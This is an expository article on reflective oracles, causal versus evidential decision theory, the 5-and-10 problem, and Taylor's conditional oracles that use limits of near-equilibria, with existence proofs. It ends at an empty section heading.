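# Counterfactuals from near-equilibria for agents with reflective oracles

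## What is a reflective oracle, and how does an agent use one to choose?

Counterfactuals from near-equilibria are Jessica Taylor's proposal in decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, for how an agent that can predict its own behaviour should evaluate the options it will not take (*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, 2018). A counterfactual here is the situation an agent considers when it works out what would happen if it took some option. An agent with its own source code and unlimited computing power may know for certain which option it will take, and it is then unclear what taking another option would mean. Taylor's answer modifies the reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) introduced in *Reflective Oracles* to give game theory a foundation in ordinary decision theory.

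A reflective oracle is a hypothetical black box that answers questions about how likely a computer program is to return a given output. The program may itself consult the same oracle.

### Programs that predict each other

Classical decision theory assumes a reasoner who can deduce what each available action would lead to from a complete description of the world. This causes a problem when the world contains a second reasoner of the same kind. Fallenstein and colleagues illustrate it with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. The obvious way for the first player to predict its opponent is to run the opponent's program. But that program begins by running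 the first player's program, which begins by running the opponent's, and so on, so neither player ever makes a choice.

A cleverer method than simulation would not help. Suppose some procedure could always determine what a program will return. Then a program could apply the procedure to itself and return the opposite of the prediction. (By a standard result of computability theory, a program can refer to its own source code.) Any prediction the procedure made about this program would be false, just as the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", has no consistent truth value. The same paradox arises between two programs playing Matching Pennies. If the first player definitely plays heads, the second foresees it and plays tails, but then the first would have foreseen that and played tails too.

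Extra computing power does not remove the problem either. A halting oracle, a black box that reveals whether an ordinary program ever finishes, can predict any ordinary program. But it cannot predict a program that has its own halting oracle, because that program could use its oracle to find out the prediction and then do the opposite (Future of Humanity Institute, 2016).

### The two conditions

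Fallenstein and colleagues escape the paradox by letting the oracle answer some questions at random. Take an oracle machine M, that is, a program that may flip coins and put questions to an oracle O, and suppose that M always finishes (strictly, with probability 1) and returns 0 or 1. The query O(M, p) asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p, where p is a fraction between 0 and 1. The oracle is reflective if, for every such M and p:

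- when P(M = 1) > p, the answer O(M, p) is 1 with certainty;
- when P(M = 1) < p, the answer O(M, p) is 0 with certainty.

If the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer 0, answer 1, or randomise between them in any proportion. P(M = 1) depends on O whenever M calls O. So we can't work out the programs' probabilities first and fill in the oracle's answers afterwards, because the answers have to be right about programs whose behaviour depends on them.

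The liar program, M = 1 − O(M, 0.5), queries the oracle about whether M returns 1 more than half the time, then returns the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query, so that M returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below a half, M would return 1 more than half the time, and the first condition would force x = 1, a contradiction. If x were above a half, M would return 1 less than half the time, and the second condition would force x = 0, also a contradiction. At x = 0.5, M returns 1 exactly half the time, so neither condition applies and there is no contradiction. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin flip, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*.

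This loses very little information. The oracle always answers yes when asked whether the liar program returns 1 with probability above 0.49, and always answers no for 0.51. A program can therefore estimate any other program's probability to any desired precision by repeatedly halving the interval. It can't get a reliable answer when the threshold exactly equals that probability, and the paradox depends on having one.

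The value x = 0.5 is a fixed point, a state of beliefs and behaviour in which the beliefs are correct about the behaviour they produce. Some programs have several. Taylor's *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* gives the example M = O(M, 0.5), a program that returns whatever the oracle predicts it will return. If the oracle always answers 1, the program always returns 1, so the answer is correct. The same is true if the oracle always answers 0, or answers each way half the time. No other value works (at x = 0.7, for example, the first condition would require x = 1), so the fixed points are x = 0, 0.5 and 1. The definition of a reflective oracle doesn't determine which one holds.

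The 2015 paper proves that at least one reflective oracle exists. The proof considers pairs of tables, one listing the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query and the other listing the probability that each program returns 1. For any such pair, the two conditions and the programs' instructions determine which pairs would be correct given that one. When a program's probability of returning 1 exactly equals the threshold, every answer from "always 0" to "always 1" counts as correct, so the correct answer doesn't jump abruptly between the two. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies to maps that send each point to a convex set of points, then guarantees that some pair is correct given itself.

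### How far such oracles can be computed

That proof doesn't show how to find the oracle. In 2016, Leike and colleagues gave a weak method for doing so by showing that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means that an ordinary program can print a series of guesses for each answer that converges on the true one, though it never shows how close the current guess is. Their program lists all possible queries. At stage k it holds provisional answers to the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 2^−k, and runs the machines in those queries for k steps to check whether the answers already break one of the two conditions. If no acceptable extension exists, it backtracks. Only finitely many extensions are possible at each stage, and the 2015 theorem guarantees that a complete set of answers exists, so every provisional answer eventually settles. No program can compute a reflective oracle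 outright. The result was still a surprise, because the first construction had left open that these oracles might be far more uncomputable. A reflective oracle is also too weak to solve the halting problem, because its randomised answers don't contain the necessary information.

Later work has mostly extended this result. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves limit-computability for programs whose outputs come from more than two symbols, and treats learning in games more fully. It constructs limit-computable strategies that, in any computable game, come ever closer to best responses to one another, even though the players do not know the game at the start. Cole Wyeth's announcement, *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, describes it as essentially a journal version of the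 2016 paper that had not yet been peer reviewed. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the reflective-oracle version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent, can be approximated by a program that improves the longer it runs, which is a better guarantee than anyone has shown for the original. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) applies the oracles to an idealised method of prediction that favours hypotheses with short descriptions. The best predictor for hypotheses that use a reflective oracle is computable with that oracle and belongs to the class of hypotheses it predicts, whereas the best predictor for hypotheses that use a deterministic oracle is never computable with that oracle.

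Although an engineer could not install a reflective oracle, it is useful for working out what perfect reasoners would do if their predictions of each other were consistent.

### Evidential and causal counterfactuals

To choose, an agent needs both an accurate predictor and a rule for evaluating each option. The two standard rules differ in which situation the agent imagines when it evaluates an option.

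Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks options by expected utility conditional on taking them. To evaluate option a, the agent starts from its probability distribution over ways the world might be, discards every possibility in which it doesn't take a, rescales the rest, and computes the average utility. The rescaled distribution is its counterfactual for a. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks options by the expected utility that would result from setting the agent's output to each one. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the usual formalisation, in which the world is a graph of causes and effects with one node for the agent's action. To evaluate a, the agent cuts the links running into that node, sets the node to a, and follows the effects downstream. Everything that is not an effect of the action stays the same, including whatever would normally have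 produced the action.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difference between EDT and CDT with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. An EDT agent treats its own action as conclusive evidence of its copy's action, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates. A CDT agent treats its copy's action as causally independent of its own, so it holds the probability q that the copy cooperates fixed. It then expects 2q from cooperating and 2q + 1 from defecting, so it defects whatever q is.

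CDT and EDT both have trouble with an agent inside a fully described world. It is unclear where CDT should cut, because an accurate physical description contains transistors or neurons and no single node labelled "the agent's action". EDT conditions on an action, which means dividing by the action's probability. If the agent is certain not to take action a, that probability is zero and the conditional expectation is undefined. The 5-and-10 problem, in which an agent that can predict its own choice chooses between a 5 dollar and a 10 dollar bill, arises because this expectation is undefined.

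### An agent built from a single query

Fallenstein and colleagues give their agent the causal rule. They model the world as an oracle machine with the agent's program A somewhere inside it, and they assume that the agent already has a causal model: a second machine, W(a), that runs the same world with the agent's action replaced by a. The question of where to cut is therefore settled by assumption. Let the actions be 0 and 1, and let the utility u lie between 0 and 1. The agent's designers write a small program E that flips a coin which comes up 1 with probability

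(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2.

The difference in utility lies between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and halving turns it into a legitimate probability. Averaged over whatever randomness the world contains, E returns 1 more than half the time exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. So the agent need only ask about that, and its entire program is

A = O(E, 1/2).

Suppose action 0 yields 20 dollars and action 1 yields 15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. Then E returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. Since this is below 0.5, the oracle must answer 0, and the agent takes the 20 dollars. If the two actions were equally good, E would return 1 with probability 0.5, and the oracle could answer either way without harm. With three or more actions, the agent compares the first two, then the better of those with the third, and so on.

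In such a simple world, the agent could run W(0) and W(1) and compare the results. It needs the oracle when the world contains other agents of the same type, because simulation would again loop forever. An agent that makes one oracle call always finishes, so other agents can safely include it in their models of the world.

Taylor's 2018 post also explains why the causal rule is easier to compute. Each causal counterfactual still contains a running copy of the agent, but the intervention overrides the copy's output, so a lone agent can ignore the copy. In an EDT agent's possible worlds, the copy's output determines what happens, so computing EDT in full never finishes without some way of taking a fixed point, even if there are no other agents.

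### Nash equilibria and independent answers

A Nash equilibrium assigns each player a strategy, possibly a random one, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. Matching Pennies has one, in which both players choose heads or tails with equal probability.

Two of these CDT agents reach it without being instructed to. Let action 1 be tails, let winning have utility 1 and losing 0, and let s and t be the probabilities that the first and second player choose tails. For the first player, tails wins with probability t and heads with probability 1 − t, so its program E returns 1 with probability (t − (1 − t) + 1)/2 = t. Its query therefore tests whether the opponent plays tails more than half the time. The same calculation for the second player gives 1 − s. A reflective oracle must then make the first player choose tails if t is above a half and heads if t is below it, and make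 the second player choose heads if s is above a half and tails if s is below it. The only consistent solution is s = t = 0.5. This is the liar program split between two players, and the oracle supplies the coin flips that game theorists call a mixed strategy.

Fallenstein and colleagues' general theorem is that the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their queries reflectively. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game with finitely many players, two actions each and rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. Which equilibrium they play depends on the oracle. For instance, if both players want to match, it is an equilibrium for both to play heads, for both to play tails, or for both to flip a coin. These equilibria correspond to the three fixed points of M = O(M, 0.5). The theorem does not determine which of them is best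 for the players.

All of this assumes that separate calls to a reflective oracle are statistically independent, even when they repeat the same query. A program that makes the liar query twice therefore gets two different answers half the time. In the matching game, players at the coin-flip equilibrium fail to match in half of all rounds because their flips are independent.

If the oracle instead made one random draw and used it to answer everybody, the players could match every time. Taylor's correlated version of the oracle works along these lines. It draws a whole table of answers from a probability distribution, and all programs read from that table. CDT agents who use it play correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal recommends an action to each player and no player gains by deviating. Correlated equilibria include all Nash equilibria and many others. The conditional oracles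 in Taylor's 2018 proposal also come from a single shared draw, so the 2015 theorem about Nash equilibria does not automatically apply to them.

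## Why can evidential decision theory with a reflective oracle settle on the worse option?

The agent in the 5-and-10 problem cares only about how much money it gets, so it should take the 10 dollar bill and leave the 5. But it is hard to write a decision procedure that reliably does this when the agent is part of the world it is reasoning about. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the problem to show why it is hard to define what would happen if an agent acted differently.

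Let the 5 have utility 1/2 and the 10 have utility 1, and suppose the agent is certain that it will take the 5. EDT's estimate for the 10 is then 0/0, which is undefined. If the agent's procedure replaces this with some number below 1/2, the agent prefers the 5 and takes it, so its certainty was correct.

An option that the agent takes with probability zero still seems to matter to EDT, because the agent has to evaluate an option in order to reject it. A commenter made this point under *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist*, replying to a reader who objected that probability theory normally lets us ignore such events. A probability-zero event adds nothing to an overall average, but EDT compares two conditional averages, and the one conditional on this event is undefined.

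### The fixed points

Let s be the probability that the agent takes the 10, and assume the agent's beliefs about itself are accurate, as a reflective oracle would ensure.

If s is strictly between 0 and 1, both conditional estimates are defined and exact. The expected utility given the 10 is s/s = 1, and the expected utility given the 5 is (1 − s)(1/2)/(1 − s) = 1/2. EDT therefore always takes the 10, which makes s equal to 1, so no s strictly between 0 and 1 is a fixed point.

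At s = 0, the agent always takes the 5, so its estimate for the 5 is correct and its estimate for the 10 is undefined. If the oracle may return any value in place of an undefined estimate, it may return a low one, which makes always taking the 5 a fixed point. At s = 1, the agent always takes the 10, so its estimate for the 5 is undefined. It gets the 10 dollars, but it may choose them because it believes that taking the 5 would be a disaster.

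*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes both of these fixed points. In it, Taylor assumed that the oracle returns arbitrary results when an agent conditions on an event of probability zero. She thought the most natural way to ask a reflective oracle conditional questions would have this effect, but said she hadn't checked, which takes a short calculation.

### Asking a reflective oracle a conditional question

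A reflective oracle only accepts questions about the unconditional probability that a program returns 1. We want to know whether the agent is more likely to win given the 10 than given the 5, where "winning" is a device for turning utility into probability: the agent always wins if it takes the 10, and wins on a fair coin flip if it takes the 5. So we want to compare

P(10 and win) / P(10) with P(5 and win) / P(5).

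Multiplying both sides by P(10) × P(5) removes the division. The comparison is then between P(10 and win) × P(5) and P(5 and win) × P(10). Each side is the probability of a pair of independent events, so a program can produce it by running the world twice. Let Q be a program that runs the world, including the agent, two separate times, and then

- returns 1 if the agent takes the 10 and wins in the first run, and takes the 5 in the second;
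- returns 0 if the agent takes the 5 and wins in the first run, and takes the 10 in the second;
- flips a fair coin in every other case.

The agent's whole program is A = O(Q, 1/2), where the answer 1 means "take the 10". Q runs the agent and the agent queries the oracle about Q, but both programs always finish because the agent makes only one oracle call.

The first case has probability s(1 − s) and the second has probability s(1 − s)/2. The coin splits the remaining probability evenly, which gives

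P(Q = 1) = 1/2 + s(1 − s)/4.

| Assumed s | P(Q = 1) | Answer the oracle must give | Resulting probability of taking the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | either | anything from 0 to 1 |
| 0.001 | about 0.50025 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.999 | about 0.50025 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | either | anything from 0 to 1 |

A fixed point is a value of s that can also appear in the last column of its own row, so the only fixed points are 0 and 1. Taylor's guess was correct, at least for this way of asking the question. When one option has probability zero, Q returns 1 exactly half the time, and neither condition on a reflective oracle applies.

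The bad fixed point belongs to a complete reflective oracle, one that is right about every other program too. The second part of Fallenstein and colleagues' existence theorem lets us fix the answers to some queries in advance and still find an oracle that is reflective on all the rest. If we fix the answer to the agent's query at 0, the agent always takes the 5 and Q returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so 0 is a permitted answer. The same argument with the answer fixed at 1 gives a reflective oracle under which the agent always takes the 10. The definition of a reflective oracle does not favour either oracle.

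The construction requires separate oracle calls to be independent. If all programs got their answers from one shared random draw, the agent would take the same bill in both runs, Q would always flip its coin, and every value of s would be a fixed point. An oracle that uses a shared draw therefore needs another way to answer conditional questions.

### Other ways of asking

A more direct method is to rerun the world until the agent takes the 10, and then report whether it won. When s is above zero, this program finishes with probability 1, and its chance of reporting a win is exactly the conditional probability we want. When s = 0, it runs forever. Under the 2015 definition, a program that may run forever is not a valid query, so the oracle can give any answer to questions about it. In the later version of the definition that Kusum uses, the oracle still assigns output probabilities to such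 a program, dividing the probability that it never finishes among the possible outputs. When s = 0 that probability is 1, so the oracle may report any expected utility between 0 and 1 for the 10, and any value below 1/2 keeps the agent on the 5.

To keep the agent from relying on a meaningless estimate, a reader of *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* suggested making it take the 10 whenever its world model predicts with certainty that it won't, which would make the prediction false. The reader was thinking mainly of agents that search for proofs. The reply was that letting an agent check whether a probability is exactly 0 brings back the liar paradox, since the agent could then take an action if and only if its probability of doing so was exactly 0.

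A reflective oracle avoids that paradox by being unreliable at the threshold, but this unreliability also makes the suggestion fail here. Suppose the agent first asks whether its probability of taking the 10 is above 0, and takes the 10 if the answer is no. At s = 0 the probability equals the threshold, so the oracle may answer yes. The agent then makes its usual query about Q, gets the answer 0, and takes the 5. A threshold slightly above zero would give a reliable answer, but an agent that applied the test to every option would have to take each one occasionally, which is a form of exploration.

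### The same mistake in other kinds of agent

The name "5-and-10" covers several related puzzles. The wiki entry *5 and 10* gives an informal one, in which an agent reasons that because it always maximises money, if it chose the 5, then 5 dollars must be more than 10. It concludes that it should choose the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a more precise version that involves no probabilities. Their agent searches for a proof of a statement like "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Consider the statement "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". If a proof of this existed, the agent would find it and take the 5. The first half would then be true because the agent gets 5, and the second half would be true because in formal logic an "if" statement with a false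 condition counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, whenever the agent can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and given enough time to search, the agent finds it and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. They admit to rigging the example a little by making the 10 the default. If the agent instead acts on the first proof it finds, its choice depends on its search order. Still, their original agent always takes the worse option if it searches for long enough, whereas the EDT agent with a reflective oracle has a good fixed point as well as a bad one.

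Agents that learn can make the mistake too. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which traders bet on them. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a trader that spends all its wealth on conditional bets to control the agent's estimates. Its bets about the option the agent takes are accurate, and the condition for its other bets is never met, so it loses no money and can repeat this in the next round. More experience doesn't correct the agent's estimate for the other option, because the agent never takes that option.

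### What causal decision theory does instead

Taylor first raised the problem as an argument for CDT, in a comment on Christiano's *EDT vs CDT* (2018), which had favored EDT. CDT never conditions on the agent's action, so it never divides by zero. In the 2015 construction, the CDT agent queries the oracle about a program that returns 1 with probability (1 − 1/2 + 1)/2 = 3/4. This is above 1/2 whatever the agent expects to do, so the oracle must answer 1 and the agent takes the 10.

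If d is the difference in utility between the options, the CDT agent asks about a probability of 1/2 + d/2, and the EDT agent asks about 1/2 + s(1 − s)d/2. The extra factor s(1 − s) appears because the EDT agent has to observe both options in the two runs, and it is zero exactly when the agent is certain of its choice (s = 0 or s = 1).

CDT gives a defined answer, but it relies on a strange counterfactual. In a deterministic universe, the laws of physics and the past state together determine what the agent does. If the agent always takes the 10, then for it to take the 5, as Taylor puts it, a physical law must be violated, and the violation could have important consequences besides the agent's choice. Suppose somebody has promised the agent 100 dollars if a law of physics is ever broken. An agent that was sure to take the 10 would then imagine that taking the 5 would also bring it the 100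 dollars, although nobody would in fact pay it. The 2015 construction avoids such questions only because its designers supply the causal model W(a) by hand.

Philosophers have found the same difficulty by a different argument. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* accepts that, if determinism is true, the standard account of counterfactuals implies that the laws would be different if you were to do otherwise. It defends CDT by arguing that this account is at fault. It offers two repairs, one that adds impossible worlds to the account and one that redescribes the troublesome decisions using rigid designators (terms that refer to the same thing in every possible situation).

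Taylor concluded that both theories have trouble with the problem, but that CDT at least always produces a defined answer. Eleven days after his original post, Christiano (2018) acknowledged in *EDT vs CDT 2* that he had left out an important argument for CDT, which is that EDT can involve conditioning on something impossible.

### How little it takes to remove the bad fixed point

The fixed point at s = 0 requires the agent to be completely certain. If s is one in a thousand, Q returns 1 with probability of only about 0.50025, but the oracle must still answer 1 because it makes no errors. The same is true if s is one in a billion. The fixed point at s = 1 does not require complete certainty. If the agent's certainty drops to 0.999, the oracle still has to answer 1, and the agent goes back to always taking the 10.

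Many fixed points are more stable than the one at s = 0. For example, the self-fulfilling program M = O(M, 0.5) has a fixed point at which it always returns 0. If we instead assume that it returns 1 a tenth of the time, the oracle must answer 0, so the program again always returns 0.

Giving every action a positive probability does not make EDT choose well in every problem. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a bad action, and takes the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent has been damaged and would pay a lot to have itself reset. Its estimate is well defined, but mixes the value of the action with the value of having been hit. In the 5-and-10 problem, the payoff depends only on which bill the agent takes, so the estimate is not distorted in this way.

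Taylor called the bad fixed point "extremely unstable", because the agent's conditional estimates are perfect as soon as it gives any probability to taking the 10. She then asked whether a variant of EDT could use this fact to always take the 10, and designed the conditional oracle for that purpose.

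## How does a conditional oracle use near-equilibria?

A conditional oracle compares two conditional probabilities directly. For example, an agent can ask it whether winning is more likely given that the agent takes the 10 than given that it takes the 5. If the agent never takes one of the bills, the oracle's answer must be a limit of correct answers as the probability of taking that bill shrinks to zero. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* defines such an oracle in several steps, then proves that one exists.

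### The oracle and the programs that use it

Taylor starts with a finite set of oracle machines that always finish and return 0 or 1. A conditional oracle O is a function that takes four machines from this set, m1, n1, m2 and n2, and returns 0 or 1. An answer of 1 means that P(m1 = 1 given n1 = 1) is larger than P(m2 = 1 given n2 = 1), and 0 means that it is smaller. The machines can call the oracle, but only on machines from the same set.

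A conditional oracle is therefore a finite table of answers. A set of k programs allows k⁴ queries, and since each answer is 0 or 1, there are 2 to the power k⁴ possible tables. Two programs give 16 queries and 65,536 tables. Four programs give 256 queries and 2²⁵⁶ tables, a 78-digit number. The definitions and the proof require only that the number of tables be finite.

Each table is deterministic, and the randomness comes from a conditional oracle distribution Q, which assigns a probability to each table. As in Taylor's earlier correlated oracles, one random draw selects a single table that every program reads. Sharing the table matters for conditional probabilities because a copy of the agent inside another program has to do what the agent does.

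Q is fully mixed if it gives every table a probability above zero. Then anything the programs would do under some table also has a positive probability, unless it requires a coin flip outcome that has probability zero.

The four-argument query includes the ordinary query as a special case. Let T be a program that always returns 1, and let C be a program that returns 1 with probability p. Conditioning on T = 1 changes nothing, so the query (m, T, C, T) tests whether m returns 1 with probability above p. In a comment on *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, a reader suggested a design with only two arguments, programs m and n that each take an action as input. The oracle would return the action a for which P(m(a) = 1 given n(a) = 1) is highest, whereas Taylor's version compares two options at a time.

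### Correct answers about a distribution

In the next definition, the queries are about a distribution Q, and the answers come from a possibly different distribution Q′. This separation lets us describe the correct answers about Q even if Q does not give those answers itself.

Write P_Q for probabilities when the table comes from Q. Then Q weakly leads to Q′ if, for every choice of m1, n1, m2 and n2 from the set:

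- when P_Q(m1 = 1 and n1 = 1) × P_Q(n2 = 1) > P_Q(m2 = 1 and n2 = 1) × P_Q(n1 = 1), a table drawn from Q′ gives O(m1, n1, m2, n2) = 1 with probability 1;
- when the first product is smaller than the second, a table drawn from Q′ gives O(m1, n1, m2, n2) = 0 with probability 1.

These products have the same form as those in the earlier query about the two bills, so comparing them is equivalent to comparing the two conditional probabilities whenever both are defined. But if n1 never returns 1 under Q, then P_Q(n1 = 1) and P_Q(m1 = 1 and n1 = 1) are both zero. Both products are then zero, so neither condition applies and Q′ may answer the query in any way. The same happens if n2 never returns 1.

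An example with one important query shows the effect. Let A be a program that returns the oracle's answer to a query q. Let W be a program that runs A and returns 0 if A returned 0, but if A returned 1, W returns 1 three quarters of the time. Let H be a fair coin flip, and let T always return 1 as before. The query is

q = (W, A, H, T),

which asks whether P(W = 1 given A = 1) is larger than 1/2. This conditional probability is 3/4 whenever it is defined, so the sensible answer is 1.

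Let s be the probability that a table drawn from Q answers 1 to q, and let s′ be the same probability for Q′. Since A returns the oracle's answer, s is also the probability that A returns 1. The copy of A inside W reads the same table as A, so both always return the same value, and P_Q(W = 1 and A = 1) is 3s/4. The first product is 3s/4 and the second is s/2. If s is above zero, the first is larger and s′ must be 1. If s is zero, the products are equal and s′ can be any probability, including zero.

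So a distribution with s = 0 weakly leads to itself, just as an ordinary reflective oracle can keep the agent choosing the 5. If Taylor had defined a reflective distribution as one that weakly leads to itself, the conditional oracle would not have solved the problem.

### Limits of fully mixed distributions

Taylor's remedy is to discard every pair (Q, Q′) in which Q is not fully mixed, and then to put back only the limits of the pairs that remain. A pair (Q, Q′) qualifies if there are two infinite sequences of distributions, Q₁, Q₂, ... and Q′₁, Q′₂, ..., such that

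- every Qᵢ is fully mixed and weakly leads to Q′ᵢ;
- the first sequence converges to Q and the second converges to Q′.

An event with probability zero under Q has a small positive probability under each Qᵢ, as long as some table allows it. Q′'s answers about the event are the limits of the correct answers as the event's probability shrinks.

In the example, discarding the pairs where Q is not fully mixed leaves only those with s strictly between 0 and 1, all of which have s′ = 1. Their limits also have s′ = 1, so the pair with s = 0 and s′ = 0 stays excluded.

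| Step | Permitted pairs | Values of s that can be paired with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Q weakly leads to Q′ | s′ = 1 if s > 0; any s′ if s = 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Keep only fully mixed Q | s′ = 1, with 0 < s < 1 | none |
| Add the limits | s′ = 1, with 0 ≤ s ≤ 1 | 1 |

When s = 0.99, the correct answer to q is always 1, and Q gives that answer 99 percent of the time. Q's answers about itself are slightly wrong, but a distribution close to Q gives the correct ones, so Q is a near-equilibrium, provided that its other answers are nearly right too. When s = 0.01, the correct answer is still always 1, but Q gives it only 1 percent of the time. Q is close to the bad fixed point at s = 0, but the correct answers about Q are at s = 1, so Q is not a near-equilibrium. There are near-equilibria as close as we like to s = 1, but none close to s = 0.

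The limits cannot supply an answer about an event that no table allows. For example, if the set contains a program that always returns 0, even a fully mixed distribution gives probability zero to its returning 1, so a query conditional on that event is unconstrained at every step. An agent avoids this problem if each of its actions is its response to some possible answer of the oracle, because for each action there is then a table that makes the agent take it.

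### The convex hull and the reflection condition

A given Q may have several permitted Q′, because different sequences that approach Q can have different correct answers. In the last step, Taylor adds all weighted averages of these distributions. To draw a table from an average of two distributions, we flip a suitably weighted coin to choose one of them and then draw a table from it. The resulting set is the convex hull of the original set, which is the smallest convex set that contains it. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

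Q leads to Q′ if Q′ belongs to this convex hull. A conditional oracle distribution is reflective if it leads to itself. In the example, all permitted distributions and their averages have s′ = 1, so a reflective distribution must have s = 1.

Taylor proves that this condition and the weaker one are the same when Q is fully mixed, because all the steps that separate them concern distributions that are not fully mixed. Taylor also proves that if Q leads to Q′, then Q weakly leads to Q′. A reflective distribution is therefore correct about itself whenever the two conditional probabilities in a query are defined and unequal. The limits add requirements for cases where a conditional probability is undefined, without relaxing any other requirement.

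An oracle's answers may still be random under a reflective distribution. In the new notation, the liar program becomes L = 1 − O(L, T, H, T), where O(L, T, H, T) is the oracle's answer to whether L returns 1 more than half the time. As with an ordinary reflective oracle, the only consistent probability for the answer 1 is one half.

### Why a reflective distribution exists

Taylor uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that some distribution always leads to itself, which none of these definitions guarantees. The theorem concerns rules that assign a set of points to each point of some space X. Wilkins (2018), in *Fixed Point Theorems and Economic Equilibria*, states it for a non-empty, compact and convex X in n-dimensional space. If the rule assigns a non-empty convex subset of X to every point and has a closed graph, then some point belongs to the set assigned to it.

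In this setting, compact means that X is bounded and includes its own boundary, so every infinite sequence in X has a subsequence that converges to a point in X. The graph of a rule is the set of all pairs (x, y) where y is in the set assigned to x. The graph is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its pairs.

The liar program gives a simple picture of the theorem. Its graph has s, from 0 to 1, on the horizontal axis and the correct s′ on the vertical axis. The correct s′ is 1 when s is below 0.5 and 0 when s is above 0.5, so the graph has one horizontal line at the top left and another at the bottom right. At s = 0.5 every value of s′ is permitted, which adds a vertical segment joining the two lines. The diagonal s′ = s crosses this segment at its midpoint, and that crossing is the fixed point. Without the segment, the graph would jump across the diagonal without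 meeting it, and there would be no fixed point. The theorem requires convex sets and a closed graph to rule out such gaps.

For conditional oracles, the points of X are distributions over the N possible tables. Each distribution is a list of N nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. These lists form a line segment for two tables, a triangle for three, and a higher-dimensional figure of the same kind for more. X is compact and convex in every case. The rule assigns to each Q the set of distributions that Q leads to. It remains to check that this rule satisfies the theorem's conditions.

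The set of distributions that Q weakly leads to is not empty, because we can construct a suitable Q′ by choosing an acceptable answer for each query separately. Each query either requires the answer 1, requires the answer 0, or allows any answer, and these requirements never conflict because each concerns only its own entry in the table. The set is also convex, because if two distributions both answer 1 to a query with certainty, any average of them does too.

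The graph of this weaker relation is closed because strict inequalities still hold after small enough changes. Suppose that Q₁, Q₂, ... converge to Q, that each Qᵢ weakly leads to Q′ᵢ, and that the Q′ᵢ converge to Q′. If the first product in some query is larger than the second under Q, it is also larger under every Qᵢ from some point on. The corresponding Q′ᵢ then answer 1 with certainty, so their limit Q′ does too. If the products are equal under Q, there is nothing to check.

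This also explains the two comparison results. The weaker relation has a closed graph, so taking limits of some of its pairs cannot produce a pair outside it. Its sets are convex, so averaging cannot do so either. Q therefore weakly leads to everything it leads to. When Q is fully mixed, none of its original pairs were discarded, so the two relations agree.

But discarding pairs creates a new problem. If Q is not fully mixed, perhaps no sequence approaches it in the required way, and its assigned set is empty. Taylor excludes this possibility by choosing any fully mixed distribution R and forming

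Qᵢ = (1 − 1/i) Q + (1/i) R

for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each Qᵢ is fully mixed because it contains a little of R, and the sequence converges to Q. Each Qᵢ weakly leads to at least one distribution, so we can choose one and call it Q′ᵢ. The Q′ᵢ need not converge, since the correct answers might keep changing along the way. Compactness guarantees that some subsequence converges, however, and its limit is a distribution that Q leads to.

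Taylor took convex hulls, so the sets are convex and only the closed graph is left to prove. Adding the limits gave the relation a closed graph, but taking hulls could have undone this. Suppose that Q₁, Q₂, ... converge to Q and that each Qᵢ leads to Q′ᵢ, which may be an average of many distributions. If the number of distributions averaged grew without bound as i increased, we would have no fixed list of components whose limits we could take.

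Carathéodory's theorem prevents this. In a plane, any point in the convex hull of a set lies in a (possibly degenerate) triangle with corners in that set, so it is a weighted average of at most three points in the set. In N dimensions, N + 1 points are enough. We can therefore describe each Q′ᵢ by a list of N + 1 distributions permitted by limits at Qᵢ and N + 1 weights. These lists also form a compact space, so a subsequence of them converges. The limiting distributions are permitted at Q, because the relation had a closed graph before Taylor took hulls. The limiting weights are still nonnegative and add up to 1. The limit of the Q′ᵢ is therefore a weighted average of distributions permitted at Q, as the closed graph requires.

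Kakutani's theorem now guarantees a distribution that leads to itself, but the proof gives no practical way to find it. For ordinary reflective oracles on certain finite sets of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues have a more constructive proof. It converts n queries into a game with n(2B + 1) players, where B is the most oracle calls any of the programs can make. Any method of finding a Nash equilibrium of this game also finds the oracle. Taylor's post contains no such construction for conditional oracles.

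### What the convex hull costs

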